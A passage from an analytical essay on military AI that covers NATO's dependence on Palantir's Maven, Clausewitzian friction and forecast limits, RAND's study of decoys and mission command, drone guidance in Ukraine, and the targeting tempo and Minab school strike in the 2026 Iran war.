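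The drawback is that allies depend on an American company and, through it, on the American government. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made this more visible, because Washington turned against a major supplier within weeks and allies had no say. NATO is fairly well protected against a repeat of that dispute because its Maven system can run any AI model, including those of the French company Mistral. NATO could therefore replace a model much more easily than the platform itself.

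Palantir says neither it nor the American government can switch off NATO's Maven (Seyfferth 2026, *Palantir versichert Europa*). David adds that NATO keeps the data on its own servers. Even if both statements are true, NATO could still lose future updates or American intelligence. In March 2025 Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and it didn't need control over Ukrainian software to do so.

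In July 2026 the leaders of France and Germany signed a declaration to build a European alternative to Palantir's software, starting from Arcadia, a French system (Stanciuc (2026), in *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). France plans to have Arcadia ready for field use by mid-2027. Germany has drawn up a shortlist without Palantir, and a person familiar with it told Reuters that the candidates wouldn't match Maven but could do about 80% of what Germany needs within a year. The Netherlands, which uses some Palantir software, wants to switch to a European product within two years.

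NATO's top commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters he had "yet to find anything" that handles such varied data as flexibly as Maven. He is an American officer, but the source on the German shortlist also thought Maven was the more capable system. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who has an obvious commercial interest, has accused European governments of recklessness for turning away from American technology (Oren (2026), in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*).

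The head of the German army, Christian Freuding, asks whether different platforms will work together smoothly (InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report, 2026). The problem would be manageable if there were only a few platforms. Linking every pair of five platforms would take ten connections, compared with 496 if each of the 32 NATO members had its own. Engineers would still have to maintain those ten connections through every update, and a failure might not appear until a crisis.

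The better choice depends largely on how soon a country expects to fight. Poland borders Russia and has good reason to take the mature system now, while insisting on control of its data. France can more safely spend a year or two with a weaker system, and doing so protects it against a change of policy in Washington.

### What AI could do about it

A frontier model can write the code that connects two allies' systems, just as it can within one force. It can also translate messages, suggest secrecy labels for old files, and draft a version of the destroyer report that gives the ship's position but leaves out the satellite image. Intelligence services already write such versions by hand so that people without the highest clearances can use the information. Writing them in seconds would help when the ship is moving and its reported position soon goes out of date.

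Screening documents automatically is riskier. If a model checks 10,000 files a day and wrongly clears one in a thousand, it releases ten secrets a day, and a single one could expose a human source. Officials could reasonably let AI clear routine ship positions while people still check the most sensitive files. But someone with authority has to set the model's rules.

Suppose each of the six requirements in the table lets 90% of urgent reports through in time, and that failures are independent. Only 53% of reports would then reach the battery ready to use (0.9^6). If AI made formats and networks work perfectly, the share would rise to 66%. If it also removed every problem with confidence and clearances, the share would be 81%. The remaining losses would come from export permission and the rules for using force.

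Those two decisions are political, and so is much of the decision about which secrets an ally may see. Like secrecy rules within one force, these limits mostly cause delay, because governments can relax them in an emergency. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US government released intelligence about the coming attack that it would normally have kept secret. But if an ally opposes the war, translation will not change its decision, and the United States can achieve only what is possible without that country's bases, sensors and weapons.

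## What AI can predict in war

Suppose the Pacific officer has overcome every obstacle so far, and the ship-matching tool shows where a Chinese destroyer is now. A commander also wants to know where the ship will be tomorrow and what its captain will do if an American submarine appears. If AI could predict this reliably, its owner would have something close to the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner expects. The oldest reason to doubt that it can is friction, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's word for the accidents, errors, fear and uncertainty that make simple things hard in war.

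### Clausewitz and Watts on friction

In *On War*, Clausewitz compares a commander to a traveller who expects an easy last stretch before nightfall, then finds no fresh horses, bad roads and darkness. None of these problems is serious alone, but an army meets a great many at once because it consists of individuals, and even the least important soldier can delay a battalion. Fog hides the enemy from the gunners, and rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

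Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, argues that technology can't abolish friction. Watts, a former US Air Force officer, finds eight sources of it in Clausewitz's *On War*. Most involve missing information, chance, human limits and an opponent who reacts. All four troubled the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, although it won easily.

The coalition had bombs accurate enough to hit a single building, but by the last days of the war it had identified fewer than half of the sites connected with Iraq's nuclear programme. This was largely because Iraq had adapted to an earlier attack. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor that could have produced plutonium. Iraq then switched to enriching uranium, using three methods at once, at dispersed and hidden sites.

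Chance mainly took the form of bad weather. On the second and third nights of the war, low cloud over Baghdad ruined more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft. Satellite-guided bombs, which work through cloud, have since removed much of this problem, but an enemy can jam satellite navigation. Watts expects that when technology reduces friction in one place, friction will generally grow somewhere else.

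Human limits showed on the fourth night of the ground offensive, when commanders who had hardly slept lost track of some units and a corps failed to take a road junction that the coalition's commander wanted. Watts cites a historian of the American Civil War who found that Confederate soldiers could stand almost anything for four days but usually cracked on the fifth.

AI should reduce this last source most, because software doesn't get tired or frightened. Watts's case is weaker here, since he often assumes that people will keep making the decisions. But software also creates problems. According to War on the Rocks, earlier American plans to connect every sensor and weapon replaced the fog of war with a "fog of systems".

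More data doesn't always make up for missing information either. In December 1941, American commanders in the Philippines learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft reached them, but the raid still surprised them because they believed that Japanese fighters on Formosa lacked the range. An AI adviser that relied on the same wrong estimate could have made the same mistake, though a good one might have checked what the estimate was based on.

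### How quickly a forecast goes wrong

Some systems magnify small errors, so a forecast soon becomes useless however good the forecaster is. Suppose a forecast of a tank column's position starts with an error of 1 kilometre, the error doubles every six hours, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 64 kilometres. The error reaches that limit after six doublings, or 36 hours.

Now suppose that better sensors cut the starting error a thousandfold, to 1 metre. The extra time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in a thousand:

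6 hours × log₂(1,000) ≈ 6 × 10 = 60 hours

The forecast now lasts 96 hours instead of 36, but another thousandfold improvement in precision, to a millimetre, would add only 60 more. Better AI helps a great deal if the old forecasts failed because of bad reasoning, but once the reasoning is good, each further day of forecast requires far greater precision.

The six-hour figure is invented, and nobody has measured a doubling time for battles. There is some evidence that battles can behave this way. Watts describes a 1991 RAND study in which James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa simulated battles with two simple equations. At each step, Blue lost one soldier for every 2,048 Red soldiers, and Red lost one for every 512 Blue soldiers. Each side called up reinforcements when its losses or the ratio of forces passed a set limit, and withdrew at another.

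When Blue started with 830 soldiers, it won every battle until Red's starting strength reached about 2,700, and Red won every battle above that. When Blue started with 500, Red could win with as few as 884 soldiers and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changed repeatedly in between. In that range, a commander who had slightly miscounted the enemy couldn't have predicted the result. Fixing the reinforcements in advance generally eliminated these reversals, so they came from decisions made in response to the fighting.

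A force with a large enough advantage can usually expect to win even if nobody can foresee how, just as a forecaster who can't predict rain on a given day next July still knows that July will be warmer than January. Total losses over a month should also be easier to predict than the fate of one platoon, because many small accidents partly cancel out.

Battles also differ from the weather in two ways that matter for AI. A commander can look again, and if a drone measures the column's position to within a kilometre every six hours, the error never grows beyond 2 kilometres. This helps more than any improvement in forecasting four days ahead. But an enemy, unlike the weather, can guess what the AI predicts and do something else.

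### Cheap prediction and human judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of whatever people need alongside it, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. In war, people need good data and clear judgment to use predictions, so they conclude that AI makes people more important.

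They narrowly define prediction as filling in missing information, such as identifying a ship's type from its radar echo, and judgment as deciding what each possible result is worth. An earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines can do the work: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
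| **Difficult aims** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

A decision to fire shows the difference between prediction and judgment. Suppose the ship-matching tool gives a 90% chance that a contact is an enemy destroyer and a 10% chance that it is a neutral tanker. If leaders consider sinking the tanker 50 times as bad as sinking the destroyer is good, the expected harm (0.1 × 50 = 5) exceeds the expected gain (0.9 × 1 = 0.9), and the crew should hold fire. They should fire only if the probability that the contact is the destroyer is above about 98%. A better tool will reach that level more often, but leaders still have to decide how much worse it is to sink the tanker.

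When Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote, most military AI classified images. They attributed the excitement about AI at the time to advances in machine learning rather than to progress towards a general artificial mind. Models now reason through unfamiliar problems and plan long tasks. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system had to build courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff offers its commander. These changes move the boundaries in the table. General models need fewer examples than narrow ones, so "sparse data" keeps AI out of fewer jobs than it did in 2020.

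Much of what they call judgment is also skill. Part of the 50 reflects a forecast of whether sinking the tanker would bring its country into the war, and an AI that had studied a century of diplomacy might forecast that better than a ship's captain. Noticing that old data no longer applies, or that an order no longer serves its purpose, is a skill too. There is no obvious reason people must stay better at any of these.

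The rest of the 50 is a choice about ends, such as how much risk sailors should accept to avoid killing civilians. In a democracy, the right to make that choice belongs to elected leaders and the officers they appoint, even if a model could predict exactly what the president would choose. Leaving the choice to them doesn't have to slow a force down, since leaders can set the number before the fighting starts. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that where people can specify their judgment in advance, machines can apply it many times over, which concentrates power at the top.

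Their conclusion therefore holds only in a weaker form. AI may reduce the number of people the armed forces need while making the choices of those who remain matter more. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects AGI to make war faster than human thought, so that the commander's stated intent becomes decisive. A vague or badly chosen intent would then cause harm before anyone could correct it.

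Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect that if AI becomes good at solving one problem, a clever opponent will present a different one, for example by spreading disinformation or dividing an alliance instead of fighting where the AI is strong. They think such wars could drag on without a clear result. The war with Iran lends some support to that warning, since Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that air power failed strategically there even with AI's help.

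### RAND's four competitions

In January 2026, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues. The study considers what would happen if human brainpower stopped being a bottleneck in war. It examines four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. It advises the American military to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

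The case for mass uses Lanchester's square law, a First World War model in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* illustrates it with 300 autonomous jets fighting 950 enemy drones, where each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win, with about 300 left.

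Germany's first jet fighter had roughly a nine-to-one advantage over the American Mustang in 1945, and the researchers doubt that any side could do much better against a capable opponent. They estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would, so 950 drones would cost about as much as 200 jets.

The law assumes that every aircraft can fight at once, which favours the larger force. Jets that fired from beyond the drones' range, or bombed their bases, could do much better than it predicts. But if the calculation is even roughly right, a lead in designing machines matters less than a lead in building them.

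The researchers are fairly hopeful about cyber defence. An attacker now needs to find only one flaw among millions of lines of code, but AI could help programmers remove most flaws before anyone uses the software. This would weaken Aschenbrenner's hacking scenario in the long run. It offers less protection while old military software is still in service, and attackers can also target the AI that guards a network.

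### Hiding from a machine

AI makes it harder to hide, because it can search far more images and signals than analysts can. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre expects this to make camouflage and decoys more valuable. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* sums up AI's main use in combat over the short to medium term as "find and fool".

Software that detects weapons can also help design decoys and disguises. To make a decoy missile launcher, an engineer starts with a detector trained to recognise real ones. A second program proposes a shape, a paint pattern and a heat source, and the detector scores how closely the result resembles a launcher. The program keeps the changes that raise the score and tries again, thousands of times. The same process finds ways to disguise real launchers if the program keeps the changes that lower the score instead. The results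 work best against the enemy's detector when the engineer's detector resembles it, so a stolen copy of the enemy's model would be extremely valuable.

Suppose an army has 20 real launchers and 180 decoys, and the enemy's detector flags 95% of the launchers and 5% of the decoys. It flags 19 launchers and nine decoys, so about two-thirds of its targets are real. If better decoys fool it half the time, it flags 19 launchers and 90 decoys, and only 17% of its targets are real. The enemy then needs nearly six missiles for each real launcher instead of one or two, and recommending targets faster would only use up the missiles sooner.

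Heitzenrater and colleagues go further and imagine "fog of war machines", software that would plan deception for a whole force. Edward Geist, one of the study's authors, proposed the idea with Marjory Blumenthal in War on the Rocks in 2019. The software would direct decoys, generate false radio traffic, move troops when no satellite was overhead, and sometimes reveal real units to add to the confusion. Geist and Blumenthal also suggest adding signs of fakery to genuine radio traffic so the enemy can't learn to tell real messages from false ones.

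China's "counter-AI" training covers disguise as well as attacks on data. In *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, Singer and Graham (2025) report that soldiers learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to recognise when their own AI is wrong.

The RAND study gives a mathematical reason why the finder may struggle. To build one picture from several sensors, software must work out which reports describe the same object. If three sensors each report ten ships, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the three lists. Computer scientists call the general problem NP-hard, which means they know of no method that solves every large case quickly.

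NP-hardness is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it describes the worst cases, and radar software finds good approximate answers to ordinary ones every day. An enemy can try to create bad cases on purpose, but a simpler and stronger argument is that even a superhuman AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. If a decoy and a launcher look the same to every available sensor, the AI can't tell them apart by reasoning.

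A decoy that fools every sensor is expensive, and at some point it costs nearly as much as the launcher it imitates. A much stronger AI might also notice a clue that the decoy's designers never considered. The advantage therefore depends on how cheaply one side can copy what the other side's sensors detect, and doesn't automatically go to the side with the better model. Decoys thus give a state that is behind in AI a fairly cheap way to protect itself.

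### Headquarters and the front

Heitzenrater and colleagues expect mission command to survive, with a senior commander setting the aim and local commanders deciding how to achieve it. They expect this even if one AI could out-think every officer, which might seem a reason to let it command the whole force from headquarters.

Their reason is that each level knows things the other doesn't. A company at the front can see that a bridge is down, but an AI at headquarters, however intelligent, will keep planning to cross it until the company's report arrives. Headquarters may know that ammunition is short and that another attack starts at dawn, which the company can't see. AI makes both levels more capable but doesn't remove this difference in knowledge, and jamming widens it.

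*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) proposes using AI to condense the flood of reports going up to headquarters and to send each unit only the information it needs. It cites research showing that more information improves people's decisions up to a point and worsens them beyond it. It also warns that a general with a clear live picture of the battlefield will be tempted to direct every platoon. An army that buys AI suited to mission command could therefore end up using it to replace mission command with centralized control.

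That temptation may be stronger in China. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (2026) finds that some Chinese military researchers favour mission command, but that it conflicts with Beijing's preference for central political control. AI might help Beijing avoid this problem if the leadership came to trust software at the front more than it trusts its officers. If it trusted neither, Chinese units would lose more than American ones whenever jamming cut them off.

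### Suffering less friction than the enemy

An army can win a battle without foreseeing it, by suffering less friction than its opponent and reacting faster. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist, complained in the margins of *On War* that Clausewitz thought too much about reducing his own side's friction and too little about increasing the enemy's (RealClearWorld, *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, 2023).

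Watts agrees that the difference between the two sides matters most. In May 1940 German commanders were often wrong about what lay ahead, but they acted so quickly that Watts compares the campaign to a chess game in which one player gets two moves for each of the other's. The Iraqis were at least as far behind in 1991. Both winners suffered plenty of friction but won within weeks.

The forecasting example shows how an army can gain an advantage by updating its picture more often, even if it can't forecast better. Suppose each army's error is 1 kilometre after each update and doubles every six hours. If one army updates every six hours, its error never exceeds 2 kilometres. If the other updates once a day, its error grows to 16 kilometres. The error of the slower army is then up to eight times as large, although both forecast equally well.

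Air combat provides evidence that better information can give one side a large advantage even when plenty of friction remains. In the early 1980s, the US military ran more than 1,200 simulated fights to test a new radar-guided missile. Better aircraft and missiles helped, but how well pilots understood who was where mattered most. The military later gave F-15 fighters a data link that showed each pilot the positions of friends and enemies and the targets that other pilots had chosen. F-15s with the link won by four to one or better against F-15s that lacked it but had the support of a radar aircraft. Watts adds that if both sides had such a link, the result would again depend mostly on the pilots.

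The benefit of speed is also limited. An AI can revise a plan in seconds, but tanks still take hours to move, and a force that reacts instantly to false signals is easy to mislead. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that armed forces should judge a team of people and AI by how well it adapts under uncertainty, rather than only by how reliable the model is. By that standard, an AI that can detect that it has been deceived is more valuable than one that is slightly more accurate on familiar targets.

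Friction therefore limits how well any force can perform. No force will see everything, predict its enemy far ahead or carry out a complicated plan without mistakes. But friction doesn't similarly limit the advantage one force can have over another, which can still be overwhelming, especially against an opponent who is slow to adapt.

The cap on absolute performance still matters for Aschenbrenner's most extreme claim, that a lead in superhuman AI could be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they launch. An army can win a tank battle by winning most of the encounters, but a single surviving nuclear missile could destroy a city. If the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37% (0.99^100). At 99.9%, there is still about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives. These figures assume that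 failures are independent, but one successful deception could hide many launchers. The attacker could instead try to disable the rival's command network, but it couldn't be sure that this had worked until the rival tried to fire.

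## What AI has achieved in Ukraine and Iran

Two recent wars test the arguments so far. Ukraine has been adding AI to its weapons while fighting for survival against a larger neighbour. The United States used AI when it bombed Iran in 2026, a much weaker opponent that couldn't threaten American survival. AI made a measurable difference in both wars, mostly by helping people do existing jobs.

### Guidance for cheap drones in Ukraine

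Steckler reports that Ukraine now approves uncrewed systems in as little as two weeks, down from an average of one to two years before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Comparing an old average with a new best case exaggerates the change, but even a two-month approval would be a large improvement.

One result of this speed is terminal guidance, software that keeps a drone on course after jamming cuts its radio link. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for about $300. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate from March 2025 that AI raises the share of drones that reach their targets from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%. These strikes remained imprecise, however, and a drone that reaches a tank may still miss the tank's weak point.

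In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told Schneider that elite pilots hit their targets up to 70–75% of the time without AI, while average pilots managed perhaps 15–20%. With AI steering the last few hundred metres, the rate rose above 80% after about half an hour of training.

If these figures are right, the module's main effect is to let an average pilot do as well as an elite one. Suppose a drone costs $500 without the module and $800 with it. An average pilot who hits 15% of the time without the module uses nearly seven drones per hit, at a cost of about $3,300. With the module, the hit rate rises to 80% and each hit costs $1,000. An elite pilot who hits 75% of the time without AI spends about $670 per hit. The module therefore saves no money for the best pilots, but an army that loses people every day can't train enough pilots to that level.

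The benefit to the whole army depends on how many drones carry the module, and many but not all do. If one in five had it, the average hit rate would rise only from 15% to 28%. Some of the figures come from companies that build guidance systems. The CSIS estimate is more than a year and a half old, and jamming and guidance have both changed since, so it is a poor guide to hit rates in late 2026.

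Ukraine still needs drone pilots. It trained more than 50,000 in 2025 and was recruiting more. Steckler found in August 2026 that many systems still needed a whole crew. One analyst attributes at least 80% of a mission's success to the pilot's skill, which seems to conflict with Joshi's half-hour of training. Most likely, half an hour is enough to learn the guidance software, but not to learn how to launch the drone, fly it across the front and pick out a working tank among wrecks and decoys.

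Swarming, in which drones coordinate with one another, has progressed less. In January 2026 The Fourth Law's chief executive called the state of swarming "overstated", though the company has an interest in selling guidance for individual drones. More ordinary obstacles include the hours engineers spend making new software work on drones that workshops have assembled by hand or 3D-printed. The catapults that launch larger drones break after about 20 launches, and Ukrainian jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones.

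American missiles have used terminal guidance for decades. Ukraine made it cheap and produced it in large numbers. Foreign companies could take part if they worked the same way. American drones did badly early in the war, but some companies then developed and tested their products at the front. Drones from companies owned by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, have since flown thousands of missions there. Fast feedback from soldiers probably helped as much as fast paperwork.

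### Why American forces struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day

Maven's stated capacity has risen from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000 with Claude's help. When the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

Over 38 days the average was about 340 targets a day, only 7% of Maven's stated capacity. The military's running totals show that the daily rate fell during the campaign, which the U.S. called Epic Fury. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reports the early count. Central Command's (CENTCOM's) *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000. The table subtracts each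 total from the next.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 2 | 250 | 250 |
| Days 3 to 13 | 4,750 | 430 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | 2,000 | 220 |
| Whole campaign | 13,000 | 340 |

These totals are rounded, so the figure for the second day is especially rough. But the rate clearly fell after the second week, even though Maven could presumably process as many targets as before.

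Different definitions may explain part of the gap between 340 and 5,000. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest and doesn't create targets directly. If the 5,000 are points of interest, many will turn out to be duplicates, empty buildings or places the military cannot lawfully attack.

Aircraft explain much of the rest. CENTCOM counted more than 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, or about 380 a day. That is roughly one target per flight, and at that ratio, striking 5,000 targets a day would take 13 times as many flights. The ratio can vary, because a heavy bomber can hit many targets in one flight and ships can fire missiles without aircraft. But LatestLY reported only 62 bomber flights in the whole campaign.

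A shortage of munitions limited some kinds of attack. Middle East Eye reported that the United States fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in four weeks, while factories make only a few hundred a year. Even if every Tomahawk hit a different target, they would account for less than 8% of the targets struck in that time, so a shortage of them can't explain the low total. A shortage of interceptors, the missiles used for defense, mattered more later. When President Trump was considering a return to full-scale bombing in July, the top US general was worried about low stocks of interceptors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump hits pause on Iran war, amid reports of depleted US munitions*. Iran would have fired back, and finding more targets in Iran does little to make up for a shortage of interceptors.

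Review could also have slowed the strikes. Under American rules, staff must positively identify a target, weigh the likely civilian harm against its military value and get legal advice before a commander approves an attack. If this took one person an hour per target, reviewing 5,000 targets a day would take 625 people working eight-hour shifts, compared with four people if each review took 20 seconds. Israeli reviewers reportedly spent about that long on each person flagged by Lavender, a system that marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at about 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. Kane and Chaudhry, who cite these figures, note that the Israeli military disputes parts of the account. A force can keep review from becoming a bottleneck by doing it badly, so a high strike rate doesn't show that targets were reviewed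 well.

By the summer there were also too few worthwhile targets. The Pentagon's new target list in May consisted largely of underground sites, scattered mobile launchers and other targets that were harder to find and destroy, according to the EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026). Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports that in July Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, advised the White House to end two weeks of bombing around the Strait of Hormuz because the military had mostly exhausted its designated targets there. Trump was meanwhile talking about attacking Iranian infrastructure and suspected nuclear sites. A target list can therefore run out because leaders have chosen to spare some sites, as well as because the enemy has few left.

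The likeliest account is that aircraft set the pace in the first weeks and a shortage of good targets did so later. Daily records from the campaign could settle it:

- A growing pile of approved targets that nobody had attacked would point to aircraft or munitions.
- A growing pile awaiting approval would point to review.
- Aircraft returning with unused bombs, or attacking the same sites again, would point to a lack of targets.

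The military presumably has these records, but it has published only totals.

AI's speed was most useful when something changed during the fighting. More than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets appeared in real time, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Planners could have prepared many of the others well before the war. Warnings to aircrew are an even clearer example. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an Air Force general who said AI cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 200 metres a second covers 240 kilometres in 20 minutes and 600 metres in three seconds. A crew that gets the slower warning may already have flown over a missile battery it could have avoided with the faster one.

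### The school in Minab

At about 11:20 local time on the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Teachers had just heard that the war had started and were sending the children home. Many parents had half an hour or less to collect them.

Reports of the number killed differ. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 in March. KEYT, carrying a CNN report, cited Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. On 9 April the local prosecutor revised an earlier total of 168 to a final 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. By October, Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, had identified at least 157 victims by name, 123 of them children. These last two counts are the most reliable, because both rest on identifying individuals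 and they nearly agree.

Old intelligence seems to have been the main cause. American planners believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, which may be why nobody had updated the file. The Pentagon's targeting software contained alerts telling users to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

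Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites press reports that officials have also blamed over-reliance on AI. Kane and Chaudhry think the evidence points to wider failures in American targeting rather than to a specific AI error. Both accounts could be right. Software could have contributed to the attack without choosing the school, because a staff preparing 1,000 strikes for one day has less time to question each of them.

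Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up the same mistake. He added that armed forces seldom ask for features that would prevent civilian harm. A simple one could block any target without a recent image, rather than show an alert that a hurried officer can dismiss. Commanders would then have to accept a shorter target list on the first day.

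The inquiry has moved far more slowly than the bombing. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, and by March it had preliminarily found that American forces were responsible. In April a general from outside Central Command submitted a first report, which the command then kept, according to lawmakers cited by the Egypt Independent. An official explained that the failures went back years and needed more study. In mid-July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders still hadn't ordered the usual intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon hadn't released them by 26 November.

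The military may have corrected its target lists in private. If it hasn't, AI has helped it strike faster but not learn faster from its mistakes.

### Thirteen thousand strikes without a victory

Central Command considers the campaign a success. Cooper says it met its military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. He told a Senate hearing in May that the bombing had significantly degraded Iran's missiles, drones and navy and cut its defence industry by 90%. Thirteen American service members had died by 8 April, a small number for a campaign of that size.

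Accounts differ on how much of Iran's missile force survived. In late March an Israeli official said that attacks had neutralised more than 335 launchers, or 70% of Iran's launch capacity. But according to Medill, a senator at the May hearing cited a reported CIA estimate that Iran still had more than three-quarters of its mobile launchers and missiles. Cooper replied that the published numbers were wrong. Some of the difference might come from launchers that Iran repaired or dug out of blocked tunnels. The number of targets struck doesn't show how much of the force survived, since a bomb that destroys a decoy or closes a tunnel for a week may count as much as one that destroys a launcher.

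The political results have been much worse for Washington. The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son took over and the war went on. According to Turse's *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran* (2026), a deal in June restored the prewar situation, with the Strait of Hormuz open and no agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. The ceasefire collapsed in July. American forces then bombed Iran for thirteen nights in a row until Trump stopped them on 24 July. JINSA's *Iran War Update 7.27.26* (2026) cites press reports that he did so because munitions stocks were shrinking and the military judged that the bombing was reaching the limit of its effectiveness.

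In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the strait, which O'Connor describes as effectively blockaded. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's losses in the November elections.

Iran doesn't need most of its weapons to close the strait. Shipping companies stay away if even a few tankers are likely to burn, so destroying 70% or even 90% of Iran's missiles may not reopen it. Aschenbrenner suggests that small drones could win a war by attacking an enemy's leaders. Khamenei's death is only one case, but it shows that a state with an agreed way of replacing its leader can survive losing one.

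Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Steckler compares the campaign to Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a notoriously poor measure of success. Maven's task was to find targets, and neither criticism shows that it failed at that. Bombing without ground troops has often failed to force a government to give in. Without AI, the United States might have done worse in the war, for example by losing more aircraft.

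The Iran war therefore supports the sceptics on a narrow but important point. Officials say AI made one step of the work more than 50 times faster, but the overall result hardly improved because that step wasn't what was preventing the United States from achieving its aims. The war provides much less evidence about an AI that could also design weapons, run factories or break into Iran's networks, because Maven did none of these things.

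### Urgency or an easy fit

Ukraine's experience suggests that urgency can remove many of the obstacles to adopting AI. The country cut its approval times, accepted failures at the front and overcame its own generals' doubts about cheap drones. It also reorganised on a large scale, and now has more than 30 training centres for drone pilots and uses about 9,000 drones a day. This happened much faster than the history of the tank or the carrier would have led one to expect. On this reading, the American delays in earlier sections mostly show how a country behaves when it doesn't feel threatened, and Replicator's slow deliveries are weak evidence of what Washington would do in a war for survival.

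On the other reading, AI spread fastest where it fitted work people were already doing. A guidance module takes over the last seconds of a flight that a pilot otherwise plans and controls. Maven helps targeting staff produce the same kind of target list they produced before. Steckler found that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes without changing how the United States fights, and suggests that targeting may be easier to automate than most military work.

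Maven is the better evidence for this second reading, because it spread quickly through a force that faced no threat to its survival. Ukraine's reorganisation is harder to interpret because, although urgency clearly drove it, the country reorganised around cheap drones with human pilots and added AI afterwards. Full autonomy has lagged even there, mainly because people still outperform the software, and political pressure can't fix that directly. Urgency seems to explain how quickly Ukraine approved its tools, while ease of fit explains which AI tools soldiers adopted first.

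Ukraine could still show whether urgency is enough for a force to rebuild itself around AI. Michael Horowitz, in the same interview as Joshi, imagined one person overseeing perhaps 50 weapons that steer themselves over the last two kilometres. If Ukraine starts to fight that way, its daily drone use should keep rising while the number of pilots it trains falls. In 2025 it was still training tens of thousands of pilots.

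## Which obstacles superhuman AI could remove

Ukraine's guidance modules and Maven each sped up one task and left people to do the rest. Superhuman AI could also work on the obstacles to its own adoption by connecting databases, writing the security documentation and redesigning the headquarters. How much this would help depends on what each obstacle consists of.

| What the obstacle consists of | Examples | What much better AI could do | What would remain |
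|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual work | Connecting old software, labelling data, writing security documents | Nearly all of it, in hours or days | Checking the results against the real world |
| Physical work | Producing drones, building data centres, live trials | Improve designs and schedules, direct robots | Materials, construction, time on the test range |
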